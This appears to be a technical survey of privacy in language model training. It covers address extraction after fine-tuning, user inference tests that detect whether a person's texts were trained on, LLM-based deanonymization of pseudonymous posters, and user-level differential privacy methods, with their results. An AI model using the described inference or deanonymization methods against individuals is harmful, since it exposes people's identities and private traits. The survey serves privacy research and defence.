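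### Leakage after further training

A test of a finished model can also miss information that becomes easier to extract later. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Sleeping Secrets*, 2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus. They then trained it on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to retrieve. When prompted directly, the model produced 42 of 100 target addresses.

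The attack then had the model guess people's addresses, kept the 50 guesses it rated most probable, and fine-tuned the model on them. The attacker had no real addresses to train on. Afterwards the model gave 63 of the 100 addresses. It still gave about 57 when the attack used only names that had not appeared in the earlier training or among the targets. Across six models with up to 4 billion parameters, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 addresses.

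Some of these successes did not depend on memorization, because a company's email addresses often follow a pattern. To check this, the team tested a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. It got 13 right, both before and after the same fine-tuning changes. Prior exposure therefore accounts for a difference of 29 addresses before the attack and 50 after it. Without this baseline, a tester would have counted correct guesses as leaks.

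The attack gained almost nothing after the developers explicitly trained the model to forget the targets. It also gained little when the pairings were random, which suggests that it depends on regularities in the addresses. An alarm code such as 4471 has no such pattern, so these results are less worrying for it than for an email address.

Li and colleagues did not test models trained with differential privacy, but fine-tuning such a model on its own output uses no further private data, so the original ε and δ would still hold after the attack. The result of an audit done before the attack might not.

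## Why several texts by one person carry a shared risk

Suppose the company trains its model on 40 of Ruth's emails, and Karl has five others. A membership inference test on those five should come back negative, because the model never trained on them. But Ruth signs every message the same way, mostly writes about tax clients and has a few favourite phrases. Training on the 40 can therefore make the other five easier for the model to predict, and Karl could use this to work out that the company trained on Ruth's email.

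*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called user inference, which reveals only that a person's texts were in the training data. This may be harmless if a company trained the model on everyone's email. It is much more harmful if the model was fine-tuned only on data from people with a rare disease, an example from the paper, because it then reveals the person's diagnosis.

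### What one person's texts have in common

In a user-specific corpus, each text belongs to a known person or account, and texts from the same source tend to resemble each other. Emails from one sender share a name, an address and a signature. Forum posts from one account may have no signature, but they often mention the same hobbies, job and town, and use similar wording and punctuation.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a rough idea of how strong the resemblance in style is. In a sample of 50, the average similarity score was 0.756 for posts by the same blogger and 0.626 for posts by different bloggers. The difference is modest, but it is enough to tell bloggers apart if someone can average it over many posts.

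Facts also accumulate across texts. Ruth, who posts on a forum under a pseudonym, might mention her job in one post, the size of her company in another and when her treatment started in a third. Many people match any one of these details, but Ruth may be the only person who matches all three.

A phrase can also appear many times in a corpus but come from only one account. Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, trained a small recurrent network on Reddit posts and looked for strings that the model predicted correctly and only one user had written. They found 3,757. Of the 759 longer than nine tokens, 728 occurred at least 50 times, mostly because bots had posted them. One bot's notice about a removed post appeared 5,377 times. By count alone, this notice would look like common text, but removing one account would remove every copy. The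 same is true of a signature or home address that one person includes in every email.

When Inan and colleagues trained a model with differential privacy for whole users at ε = 3.28, it predicted none of these strings, but its perplexity rose from 69 to 290. As with single records, not every correct prediction was a leak, because a model trained only on news predicted 159 strings that each came from just one Reddit user.

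### A mixture of writers

Kandpal and colleagues describe a user-specific corpus as a weighted mixture. Each user u has a distribution Dᵤ over the texts they might write, and a weight αᵤ, which is their share of the data. The distribution of the whole corpus is

D = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + αₙDₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Drawing a text from the mixture means picking user u with probability αᵤ and then drawing a text from that user's distribution. If Ruth wrote 2% of the company's email, her α is 0.02, and her distribution gives a high probability to emails about tax that end with her signature.

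Ordinary training treats each email as a separate text, regardless of who wrote it. But a model that gets better at predicting Ruth's 40 emails usually also gets better at predicting other emails she might write. Kandpal and colleagues found that as fine-tuning went on, the loss kept falling on unused texts by people in the training data but rose on texts by everyone else. They call this user-level overfitting, and the gap between the two losses was almost perfectly correlated with the success of their attack.

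### The user inference test

The attacker needs a few texts by the person, a way to get the model's probability for each text, and a reference model that was not fine-tuned on the person's data. The reference can be the same model before fine-tuning. The test has four steps:

1. Collect m texts by the person, which need not be in the training data.
2. For each text x, divide its probability under the fine-tuned model, p(x), by its probability under the reference model, q(x), and take the logarithm.
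3. Average the m results.
4. Conclude that the person's data were in the training set if the average is above a chosen threshold.

The score is therefore

T = (1/m) · Σ ln( p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ), with i running from 1 to m

If three of Ruth's emails give log ratios of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8, the score is their average, 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, Karl would conclude that the company had trained on her email, even though one of the ratios was negative. As in tests on single records, the reference model matters because some texts are easy for any model to predict. With m = 1, the test is a standard membership inference test.

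Averaging the log ratios of a person's emails cancels out some of the random variation between them. Suppose the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are 0.2 higher on average for people in the training data. If Karl has one email from a person in the data and one from a person outside it, the first will have the higher log ratio about 61% of the time. If he has 16 independent emails from each and compares their averages, the figure rises to 87%. This percentage is called the AUROC, and 50% is no better than guessing.

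Averaging over more texts helps less with real emails and articles, because texts from one source are not independent and averaging cannot remove lasting differences between sources. On news articles, Kandpal and colleagues' AUROC rose only from 62% with one article per website to 68% with 50. For example, if Ruth's colleagues write much as she does, fine-tuning on their emails would raise her score even if the company left hers out.

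The attack also requires access to the model's probabilities. It does not work as described on a chatbot that returns only text, and Kandpal and colleagues leave open how to adapt it.

### Share and distinctiveness

Kandpal and colleagues also derive limits on the average score for a person who is in the training data. They assume that the fine-tuned model matches the mixture D exactly, and that the reference model matches the mixture without that person, written D₋ᵤ. For a given text, let r be its probability under the person's distribution divided by its probability under everyone else's. The ratio in step 2 is then

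p(x) / q(x) = 1 + αᵤ · (r − 1)

Since ln(1 + t) is never more than t, the average score is at most αᵤ times the average of r − 1. For the lower limit, p(x) is always greater than αᵤDᵤ(x), so the logarithm of the ratio is greater than ln αᵤ + ln r. Averaging over the person's texts gives

ln αᵤ + KL(Dᵤ‖D₋ᵤ) < average score ≤ αᵤ · χ²(Dᵤ‖D₋ᵤ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of ln r over the person's texts, and the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of r − 1. Both are zero if the person writes exactly like everyone else and grow as the person's writing becomes more distinctive. A person is easier to detect if they contributed a larger share of the data or if their texts are more unusual.

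Suppose Ruth wrote 1% of the company's emails, and half of hers concern tax treaties, compared with 1% of everyone else's. If this is the only difference between her emails and the others, r is 50 for an email about treaties and about 0.5 for any other. Her average score is 0.20, just below the upper limit of 0.24. If she had written only 0.1% of the emails, her average score would be 0.02. If she wrote about treaties as rarely as her colleagues, it would be zero however many of the emails she wrote.

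The lower limit is −3.0 in this example, which is uninformative because the average score cannot be negative under these assumptions. The limit is useful only when KL is greater than ln(1/αᵤ), which is about 7.9 for a person who contributed one part in 2,597 of the data. A 250-token comment would reach this if each token were on average about 3% more likely from that person than from other people, which seems like a small difference.

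The experiments below show that long forum comments often do not reveal their authors as easily as the theory suggests, because a real model does not learn each person's distribution exactly. The limits are a good guide to who is at greater risk, but not to how large the risk is.

### Results on email, news and forum comments

Kandpal and colleagues tested the attack on the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, a family of models from 2021. They fine-tuned it on text from half the users in each corpus and kept the other half for comparison. They also held back a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker.

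If all users had contributed equally, each of the 136 Enron senders would account for 0.74% of the Enron corpus, about 38 times the 0.019% that each of the 5,194 Reddit users would account for in the Reddit corpus. Only half the users were in the training data, so each of their shares of that data would be twice as large.

| Corpus | What counts as a user | Users | Median texts per user | Average share of training data | AUROC |
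|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender's address | 136 | 279 | 1.5% | 88% |
| CC News articles | Website | 2,839 | 87 | 0.07% | 66% |
| Reddit comments | Account | 5,194 | 144 | 0.04% | 56% |

The theory predicts this order, but the table cannot separate the effects of share and distinctiveness, since emails also contain names and signatures. A comparison within Reddit separates them better. The AUROC was 60% with 2,774 users from four months of comments and 56% with 5,194 users from six months. The comments were of the same kind, so each user's smaller share is the most likely reason for the drop.

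Despite the AUROC of 88%, an attacker could rarely be sure whether a particular Enron employee's emails were in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 4.4% of the senders in the training data, about the same as for news websites. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it detected 57% of senders, compared with 18% of websites and 15% of Reddit users, so an attacker could still draw up a list of likely participants that was much better than chance.

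GPT-Neo's pre-training data included parts of all three corpora, with text from users in both halves. Kandpal and colleagues expect that this weakened the attack, because the model had already learned something about the users it was not fine-tuned on.

### Shared phrases, data limits and duplicates

Kandpal and colleagues created canary users to measure the effect of something like an email signature. For each one, they copied a short phrase from one of a real user's texts and inserted it at a random place in each of the others. A shared phrase of 5 tokens raised the AUROC from 63% to 69% for news websites, and one of 10 tokens raised it from 56% to 65% for Reddit users. The phrase need not be private. "Kind regards from the tax desk" would be enough if Ruth always wrote it and nobody else did.

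Limiting how much each user contributes can nearly eliminate the risk. With 100 articles per canary website, the AUROC was 77%, and with five it was close to random guessing. But this works only when there are many users. The Enron training set had about 41,000 emails from 68 senders, so a limit of five per sender would leave only 340.

Removing duplicates takes fewer resources. In the news corpus, 11% of articles were exact copies of another article from the same website, often because the software that collected them had saved a standard notice instead of the story. One consumer website's advice about choosing a care home appeared about 3,000 times. Without the copies, the AUROC fell from 66% to 59%. Some of the apparent risk for news websites therefore came from bad data collection. The Enron and Reddit data had no such duplicates, so duplication cannot explain those results.

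Stopping training early helped less, because on the news corpus the attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the fine-tuning, long before the model stopped improving. Clipping gradients without adding noise made no difference, because the gradients of canary users were no larger than anyone else's.

### Protecting one email at a time

Kandpal and colleagues also trained on the Enron emails with differential privacy, using a single email as the unit and a δ of 10⁻⁶.

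| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Senders detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Senders detected at a 5% false-positive rate | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Loss on unused emails | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

Protecting single emails at ε = 2 cut the AUROC from 88.1% to 64.7%. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to 8.8%, or from three to six of the 68 senders in the training data. The most exposed senders were still detectable despite the noise, but the rise is too small to show that the noise made anyone easier to detect.

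The guarantee does not imply that it should hide them. By group privacy, an ε of 2 per email gives no guarantee for a person with eight or more emails, and every sender in this corpus has at least 28. AUROC may also have fallen because the private models learned less about email in general. Ordinary training reached the same loss as the ε = 32 model after a third of one pass through the data.

### Newer tests and larger models

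Larger models memorize more individual records, but it is not clear that they make user inference easier. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the news experiment on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, ten times as many as the first, and the AUROC was 65.3%, compared with 65.8% for the smaller model. The larger model predicted all the articles better, including those from websites it had not trained on, so the gap that the attack exploits stayed about the same. However, both models are very small by current standards, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

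The follow-up *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, November 2026) uses the same 125-million-parameter model, so it does not settle the question. It improves how the attacker combines a person's texts. For each text, the attacker first calculates how many texts by people known to be outside the training data score at least as high. The rarer such a score is, the more the text counts as evidence, up to a cap that stops one email with an unusually high score from deciding the result.

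In their example, one person has two texts, each with a score that 15% of outside texts would match or exceed. A second person has one text whose score only 1% would match or exceed and one completely ordinary text. Without a cap, the second person looks more suspicious. With the cap set at 5%, the first person does, because both of that person's texts are somewhat unusual.

| Corpus | AUROC with a plain average | AUROC with the capped score |
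|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| Reddit comments | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| CC News articles | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| Chromium developers' comments | 61.8% | 63.5% |

The gains are small, and at a false-positive rate of about 10% on Enron, the plain average detected more senders, 42% against 33%. The rule for setting the threshold is more useful. The attacker ranks the person's score among those of known outsiders, which limits the chance of a false accusation as long as the person is comparable to those outsiders. A strict limit requires many outsiders. Liu and colleagues used 25 for the capped score on Enron, so even a person who outscored all of them would have a p-value of 1 in 26, or 3.8%, which is too high for a false-positive limit of 1%.

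Liu and colleagues leave other model sizes to future work, so the evidence on larger models is indirect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports a best AUROC of only 68% for single-record tests on the OLMo 2 models, with similar patterns for OLMo 3. Detecting a person in pre-training data may well be difficult too, since almost everyone's share of the trillions of tokens is tiny. Fine-tuning on a company's email differs because one employee can easily account for 1% of the data, however large the model is.

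A person's texts can also leak through artificial text that a model generates. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) treats everything one user wrote as a single record. The researchers generated artificial text from some users' data, held back other users' data, and looked for rare details from both groups in the output. In a finance dataset, 763 personal details in the artificial text matched real ones, but the researchers classed 271 of them as phantoms, meaning matches that would have been just as likely without the person's data.

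### Traits and accounts without training

Phantoms show that a model can produce a true detail about someone without having trained on that person's texts. A model can do this much more reliably if someone gives it the texts to read. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form of the attack, in which a model with fixed parameters reads a user's posts, which need not be in any training set, and infers traits such as age, location or gender.

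*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had inferred personal traits from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Lermen and colleagues also identified people by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real names, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A system with web search then named 67% of them correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so people who are careful about their anonymity would probably be harder to identify.

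In another test, the team split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart. Choosing from 10,000 candidates, the system matched the two parts for a third of the users, and 99% of its matches were correct. Both parts came from the same account, so they may be more alike than posts from two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps separate.

The amount of text made a large difference, as it does in user inference. Lermen and colleagues also matched people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in specialized ones. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A list of ten films can identify a person even when no single title on it would.

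These results depend mainly on what people write about, but style alone can be enough to identify some well-known writers. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that in April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage of hers, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Stevens, a much less famous blogger, got the same result from Claude in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. These are anecdotes about a few writers, and Piper points out that her passage was clearly the start of a political column, which narrowed the field.

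Piper's case lies between the two kinds of risk. The model probably recognized her style because it had trained on her published articles, but it had not trained on the passage she gave it. Lermen and colleagues cannot rule out a similar effect in their tests, since the models had probably trained on Reddit and Hacker News. They doubt that memorization explains the results, because the models found many more matches when allowed to reason for longer.

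The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Ruth describes her job and her treatment on a public forum, anyone can give those posts to a model and ask who wrote them. Neither differentially private training nor leaving her posts out of every training set would prevent this. Outsiders cannot read her work email, however, so a model trained on it may be their only way to learn anything from it. Training that protects everything one person wrote can help in that case.

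The two risks can also combine, because user inference requires some texts by the target, and an outsider who links a forum account to Ruth then has some of hers. If she writes on the forum much as she does at work, the outsider could use those posts to test whether the company trained its model on her email.

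## Protecting everything one person wrote

To protect all 40 of Ruth's emails with a single ε, the company has to limit their combined effect on the model and add enough noise to hide it. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) and independent work by Chua and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Record sampling fills each batch with randomly drawn emails, as ordinary DP-SGD does, but uses only a few emails from each person. User sampling draws people at random and combines each person's emails before adding noise.

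### Record sampling and user sampling

Record sampling keeps at most k records from each user and runs ordinary DP-SGD on those records, clipping each record's gradient to length C.

The developer picks an ε and calculates how much noise is needed to guarantee that ε for any group of k records. No user has more than k records, so the same ε holds for every user.

User sampling repeats these steps:

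1. Draw a random batch of users.
2. Pick up to k records from each of them.
3. Compute the gradients of these records and average them for each user.
4. Clip each user's average to length C.
5. Add up the clipped averages, add noise and update the model.

The privacy accounting is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with users in place of records.

Suppose C = 1 and two of Ruth's emails have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). Record sampling clips them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so if both are in the batch, they move the sum by 1.41. Two emails with gradients in the same direction would move it by 2, and k such emails would move it by k. User sampling averages the two gradients to (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, and clips the result to (0.6, 0.8). With user sampling, Ruth can never move the sum by more than 1, however many of her emails the training uses.

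For record sampling, the general group privacy formula demands far more noise than necessary, because it ignores the random draw. If k is 10 and each record has a 1% chance of being in a batch, 90.4% of batches contain none of Ruth's emails, 9.1% contain one and only 0.4% contain more. Charles and colleagues prove that the worst case is equivalent to a simple guessing game. At each training step the attacker sees one random number, which comes from one of two distributions:

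N(0, σ²) without Ruth's data, or N(J, σ²) with it, where J is drawn from Binomial(k, p)

p is the chance that a given record is in the batch, J is the number of Ruth's records in the batch, and σ is the noise level in units of C. Standard software can calculate ε from this. This ε grows roughly in proportion to k, while the general formula grows exponentially. No smaller ε would be correct for every dataset.

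### Choosing k

With record sampling, a larger k lets the model learn from more text, but the noise must then be large enough to protect a user with k records, even if most users have only two. With user sampling, k does not affect the noise as long as the number of users per batch stays the same, but a larger k takes more computation because each user requires k gradients. If the developer can compute only a fixed number of gradients per step, more text per user means fewer users per batch.

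Charles and colleagues suggest a rule for each method. For record sampling, they set k to the median number of records per user. This was close to the best value on both datasets, about 128 for posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 16 for news articles grouped by website. For user sampling, they estimate whether doubling k or the number of users would reduce the noise more, make that change, and repeat until they reach the computing budget. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, increasing the batch to 512 users before taking a second record from anyone worked best. With larger budgets, 4,096 users with 64 records each gave better predictions than 1,000 users with 256 each, for about the same computation.

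Chua and colleagues' results on the Enron emails fit these rules less well. The table gives the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model.

| Method | Privacy | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record sampling | ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| Record sampling | ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| Record sampling | No noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |
| User sampling | ε = 1 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 |
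| User sampling | ε = 8 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 |
| User sampling | No noise | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 |

The median Enron sender has two records, so the median rule would choose k = 2, which was the worst of the three values for record sampling. This is not quite a fair test of the rule, because Chua and colleagues repeated emails from senders who had fewer than k. For user sampling on Enron, k = 5 did worse than k = 2 at both values of ε, although they conclude that a larger k consistently helps.

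The developer's choice of records also matters. On Enron, record sampling worked best with each sender's longest emails. User sampling worked better with passages cut at random from all of a sender's emails joined together, which is possible because user sampling does not need fixed records.

### How much user-level protection costs

After tuning both methods, Chua and colleagues found almost no difference between them on Enron.

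| ε per sender | Perplexity with record sampling | Perplexity with user sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

Without noise, perplexity was about 19, so protecting privacy raises it by at least 9, while the choice of method changes it by at most 0.2. Record sampling needs few changes to existing software, which may matter more to a company than such a small difference.

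An ε of 1 per sender would protect Ruth well against Karl's user inference test. Raising ε to 8 improves perplexity but guarantees little protection against the test.

Even these values of ε are optimistic, because both teams calculated them for batches drawn at random but shuffled the data in practice. Charles and colleagues warn against reporting guarantees calculated this way for sensitive data.

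A more advanced user-sampling algorithm, designed by Asi and Liu, did not help. It needs less noise when different users' gradients are nearly the same, but Chua and colleagues calculated that the gradients would have to be within about a tenth of the clipping length of one another. In their data the typical distance was about the full clipping length, because people write about different things.

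Charles and colleagues worked with much more data and a 350-million-parameter model. Their Stack Overflow dataset has about 136 million posts by 342,477 users, and CC-News has 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites. With the same number of gradients per step, user sampling did at least as well as record sampling in every Stack Overflow test. On CC-News it did better in many tests, mainly those with a small ε or a large amount of computation. Fine-tuning with either method always improved the model.

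Their analysis of the noise helps to explain this. Let L₁ be the length of the longest gradient of a single record and L₂ the length of the longest average for a user. If each user has k records, record sampling adds less noise when

L₁ · σ₁ < k · L₂ · σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels that the two methods need for the same ε. If all of a user's gradients point the same way, L₂ equals L₁, and Charles and colleagues conjecture that record sampling then never adds more noise. If the gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel and L₂ is only L₁/√k. With k = 16, this makes the right-hand side four times smaller. User sampling therefore suits someone who writes about tax, holidays and chemotherapy better than a bot that keeps posting the same notice.

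Google's later summary, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), also reports that user sampling is usually better. But for CC-News, it lists cases "where we wanted more privacy" among the exceptions, which is the opposite of what the 2024 experiments found. Tests on artificial data in the 2024 paper also favoured user sampling at small ε, so the summary is probably wrong on this point unless later experiments changed the result.

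CC-News has too few websites for good user-level protection, so Charles and colleagues calculated ε as if it had ten times as many. The results show what a larger dataset might allow, but the stated ε does not hold for the actual dataset. When the team varied the assumed number of websites, record sampling benefited more than user sampling from additional websites, but less from additional computation.

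### Private keyboard models

User sampling began with phone keyboards that suggest the next word. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a next-word model on what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages. One person may type the same sensitive phrase many times, so they made the user the privacy unit.

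Their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, adds privacy to federated learning, a form of training in which the text stays on each phone. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw users at random and send the current model to their phones.
2. On each phone, train the model for a while on the user's own text and record the total change in its parameters.
3. Clip this change to a maximum length.
4. Average the changes on a central server, add noise and update the shared model.

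The main difference from user sampling in a data centre is that each phone takes several training steps before it reports a change.

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public dataset with 763,430 users. Without privacy protection, a model that trained on 100 users per round predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time. The private model reached the same accuracy with an ε of 4.6, but it needed about 5,000 users per round and 60 times as much computation. More noise lowered ε to 2.0 and accuracy to 16.3%. With 100 million users, which a keyboard company may have but Ruth's employer does not, the same training would have had an ε of 1.2, because each person would have taken part in far fewer rounds.

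Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, then used the method for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They trained a 1.3-million-parameter model on Spanish text for about three weeks, using 20,000 phones in each round. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.8 times the most that any one phone could contribute. In live use, the model's top suggestion was right 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the older system.

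However, they could not state an ε for this training run. The proof holds only if the server samples uniformly at random from a known number of available phones, and in practice the set of available phones keeps changing. The team instead tested for memorization with simulated phones that contained canaries, each made of five random Spanish words. The simulated phones took part far more often than real ones, and even the rarest canary appeared about 1,150 times during training. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the model did not memorize the canaries even after thousands of repetitions, though they acknowledge that a better attack might reveal more.

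Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) simulated federated training on Stack Overflow posts to examine which parts of it reduce memorization (*Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning*). They planted 90 canaries and counted one as memorized if the model ranked its last three words above two million random alternatives.

| Training with 5,000 users per round | Canaries memorized | Next-word accuracy |
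|---|---|---|
| Posts shuffled among artificial users | 65 | 23.7–24.6% |
| Posts grouped by their real users | 26 | 24.5% |
| Posts grouped by their real users, with DP-FedAvg | 12 | 23.3% |

Grouping the posts by user reduced memorization more than the noise did, although grouping gives no guarantee. Thakkar and colleagues suspect it helps because all the copies of a canary on one phone contribute to a single update. The private model had an ε of 18.8, which allows a likelihood ratio of 146 million even for one person, and each canary was planted among about eight or more people. The guarantee therefore did not rule out memorizing any of the canaries. The drop from 26 to 12 was observed in testing, and a stronger attack might not confirm it.

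Later keyboard models did get formal guarantees. The server can avoid having to pick phones at random by correlating the noise it adds, so that part of one round's noise cancels out in later rounds. The proof then requires a limit on how often each phone takes part and a minimum gap between its turns. Charles and colleagues report that companies have used such algorithms to provide user-level guarantees, citing *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). In 2025, Ganesh and Charles described user-level privacy as common in federated training on phones.

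User-level protection for much larger language models is still mostly limited to experiments like those on Enron and Stack Overflow. Newer work on private training does not always protect whole users. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a single prompt as the unit of protection, so someone who sends a chatbot hundreds of prompts gets a much weaker guarantee for all of them together.

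### Email with several owners

Text that someone types on their own phone clearly belongs to them, but an email often has several owners. Suppose Ruth writes to Owen and Dina, and Owen's reply quotes her message. Chua and colleagues treat the sender as the user and create one record per recipient. The duplication does no harm here, because both copies of Ruth's message belong to her and the guarantee covers them together. The quotation is a bigger problem, because Owen sent the reply and Ruth's words are therefore part of his data. Removing everything she sent leaves them in place.

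Chua and colleagues avoid some of this by deleting forwarded emails, but that discards data, and ordinary replies can also contain quoted text. Hu and colleagues cite multiple recipients and quoted text as one reason they protected single emails in their own Enron experiments.

Ganesh and colleagues allow each email to belong to several people. They represent the dataset as a hypergraph, a network in which each person is a point and each email is a link joining its sender and all its recipients. Under their definition, called fixed-graph differential privacy, two datasets are neighbours if they have the same network and differ only in the text of emails linked to one person. This means the model would be nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email Ruth had sent or received. Owen's reply is one of those emails, so the guarantee covers the quotation.

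The definition makes training harder. Simple user sampling no longer works, because the same email would count towards several people's averages. Ganesh and colleagues use record sampling instead, which requires selecting emails so that nobody appears more than k times. Ruth's thread shows how much text this can exclude.

| Email | Belongs to, if only the sender counts | Belongs to, if recipients count too |
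|---|---|---|
| Ruth to Owen and Dina | Ruth | Ruth, Owen, Dina |
| Owen to Ruth | Owen | Owen, Ruth |
| Ruth to Owen | Ruth | Ruth, Owen |
| Owen to Karl | Owen | Owen, Karl |

With k = 2, the company can keep all four emails if only senders count, but only two if recipients count too, because Owen appears in every email. Someone who corresponds with the whole office would limit how much of everyone's text the company could use.

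Finding the largest possible selection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every dataset. Ganesh and colleagues use a simple procedure that starts with the emails that involve the fewest people and keeps each one unless it would put someone over the limit. They tested it on abstracts of scientific papers, counting every coauthor as an owner of the abstract. With k = 2, it kept 370,019 abstracts, about a fifth of the data, compared with 374,663 for the largest selection.

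The simple procedure therefore gets close to the maximum, but it favours abstracts with few authors, which turned out to be less useful for training. A random selection of the same size improved predictions about as much as raising ε by 40% did, although it would not have met the privacy limit. Using some abstracts more than once also helped, because a larger dataset needs less noise. Ganesh and colleagues did not test email, where the procedure would tend to drop messages to large groups.

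Fixed-graph privacy protects what people wrote but not who wrote to whom. If Ruth often emailed a cancer clinic, the guarantee would not formally hide that fact. Node privacy, a stronger definition, would hide it by comparing datasets with and without Ruth and all her emails, but known algorithms for it are too slow for training even modest language models. Ganesh and colleagues point out that their procedure selects emails without looking at the text, and consider a practical attack through the network unlikely.

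The definition also leaves the company to decide whom an email belongs to. The company could extend Ruth's protection to Owen's message to Karl by also assigning emails to the people they mention, but it would first have to find those mentions.

### User-entity privacy

In *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models*, Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022) try to protect people both as writers and as subjects of other people's text. Under their definition, neighbouring datasets can differ in one user and one sensitive entity, such as a name, place or organization. One dataset lacks every sentence the user wrote and every sentence by anyone that mentions the entity. If the entity is the name "Ruth", the missing sentences include Owen's sentence asking Karl to look after Ruth's clients because she has cancer.

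Named-entity software finds the entities. Lai and colleagues found that it caught over 94% of what human annotators marked as sensitive. To cover the rest, they treat each sentence without a detected entity as an entity of its own. Each training round then has four steps:

1. Draw 5% of the users, half of the detected entities and all of the extra sentences.
2. For each of these users, compute an update from their sentences that contain a drawn entity or are among the extra sentences.
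3. Clip each user's update.
4. Average the updates, add noise and change the model.

On news articles at ε = 0.19, a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 25.3 to 26.0, depending on which types of entity the method protected. This was nearly as low as the 25.0 from training without privacy. User-level training at the same ε gave 36.1, and removing the entities from the text gave 35.9.

These figures warrant caution. Neighbouring datasets under this definition can also differ in a user alone, so every user-entity guarantee is also a user-level guarantee with the same ε. Because a stricter requirement cannot be easier to meet, the advantage must come from differences between the two algorithms or from the way Lai and colleagues calculated ε. Their calculation lowers ε because each round uses only some of the users and entities. But a name that most people mention can affect every round in which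 the method draws that name, whichever users it draws, so an ε of 0.19 is probably too low for such a name.

The definition also counts a sentence as a mention of someone only if it contains their name. If Owen had written to Karl, "Could you look after Ruth's clients until June? She has cancer", the second sentence would not count as a mention of Ruth. Removing everything she wrote and every sentence with her name would leave "She has cancer" in the training data.

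## Encyclopedic text used as private data

User-level protection requires a record of who wrote each text. Many experiments on private language models instead use Wikipedia articles without their authors' names and treat them as if they were private data. The articles are already public, so a failed experiment reveals no private information. But without the names, researchers have to decide what to treat as one person's data.

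### WikiText-103

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced WikiText-103, which has 28,475 training articles and 103,227,021 tokens, most of them whole words, numbers or punctuation marks. It includes only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured, meaning reviewers found them well written, accurate and stable. WikiText-2, the smaller version used in several experiments above, has 600 training articles.

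Merity and colleagues created WikiText-103 to test whether a model could use information from much earlier in a text, for example to predict the name of a person introduced two paragraphs before. The standard benchmark at the time had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, which left out most rare names. A model therefore scores better on WikiText-103 if it predicts rare names correctly. Merity and colleagues were not studying privacy, though, and in private email a correctly predicted rare name may be a leak.

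The team also replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times with a placeholder, which affected about 400,000 tokens (0.4%). This is a crude form of redaction, because it removes any name that occurs only once or twice in the corpus. The dataset's web page, Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*, also has a raw version that keeps these words. A test of memorization could therefore give different results on the two versions.

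### Who could be harmed

Many of the articles mention real people. One sample on Salesforce's page, about a 1989 video game, names the head of Nintendo and two of its designers. In WikiText-2, the simplest of Shi and colleagues' four detectors marked 11.3% of the tokens as people, organizations, dates or locations. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) is therefore wrong to say that WikiText-103 and its other dataset "seemingly do not contain personally identifiable information". The paper's other argument, that the text was already public, is much stronger.

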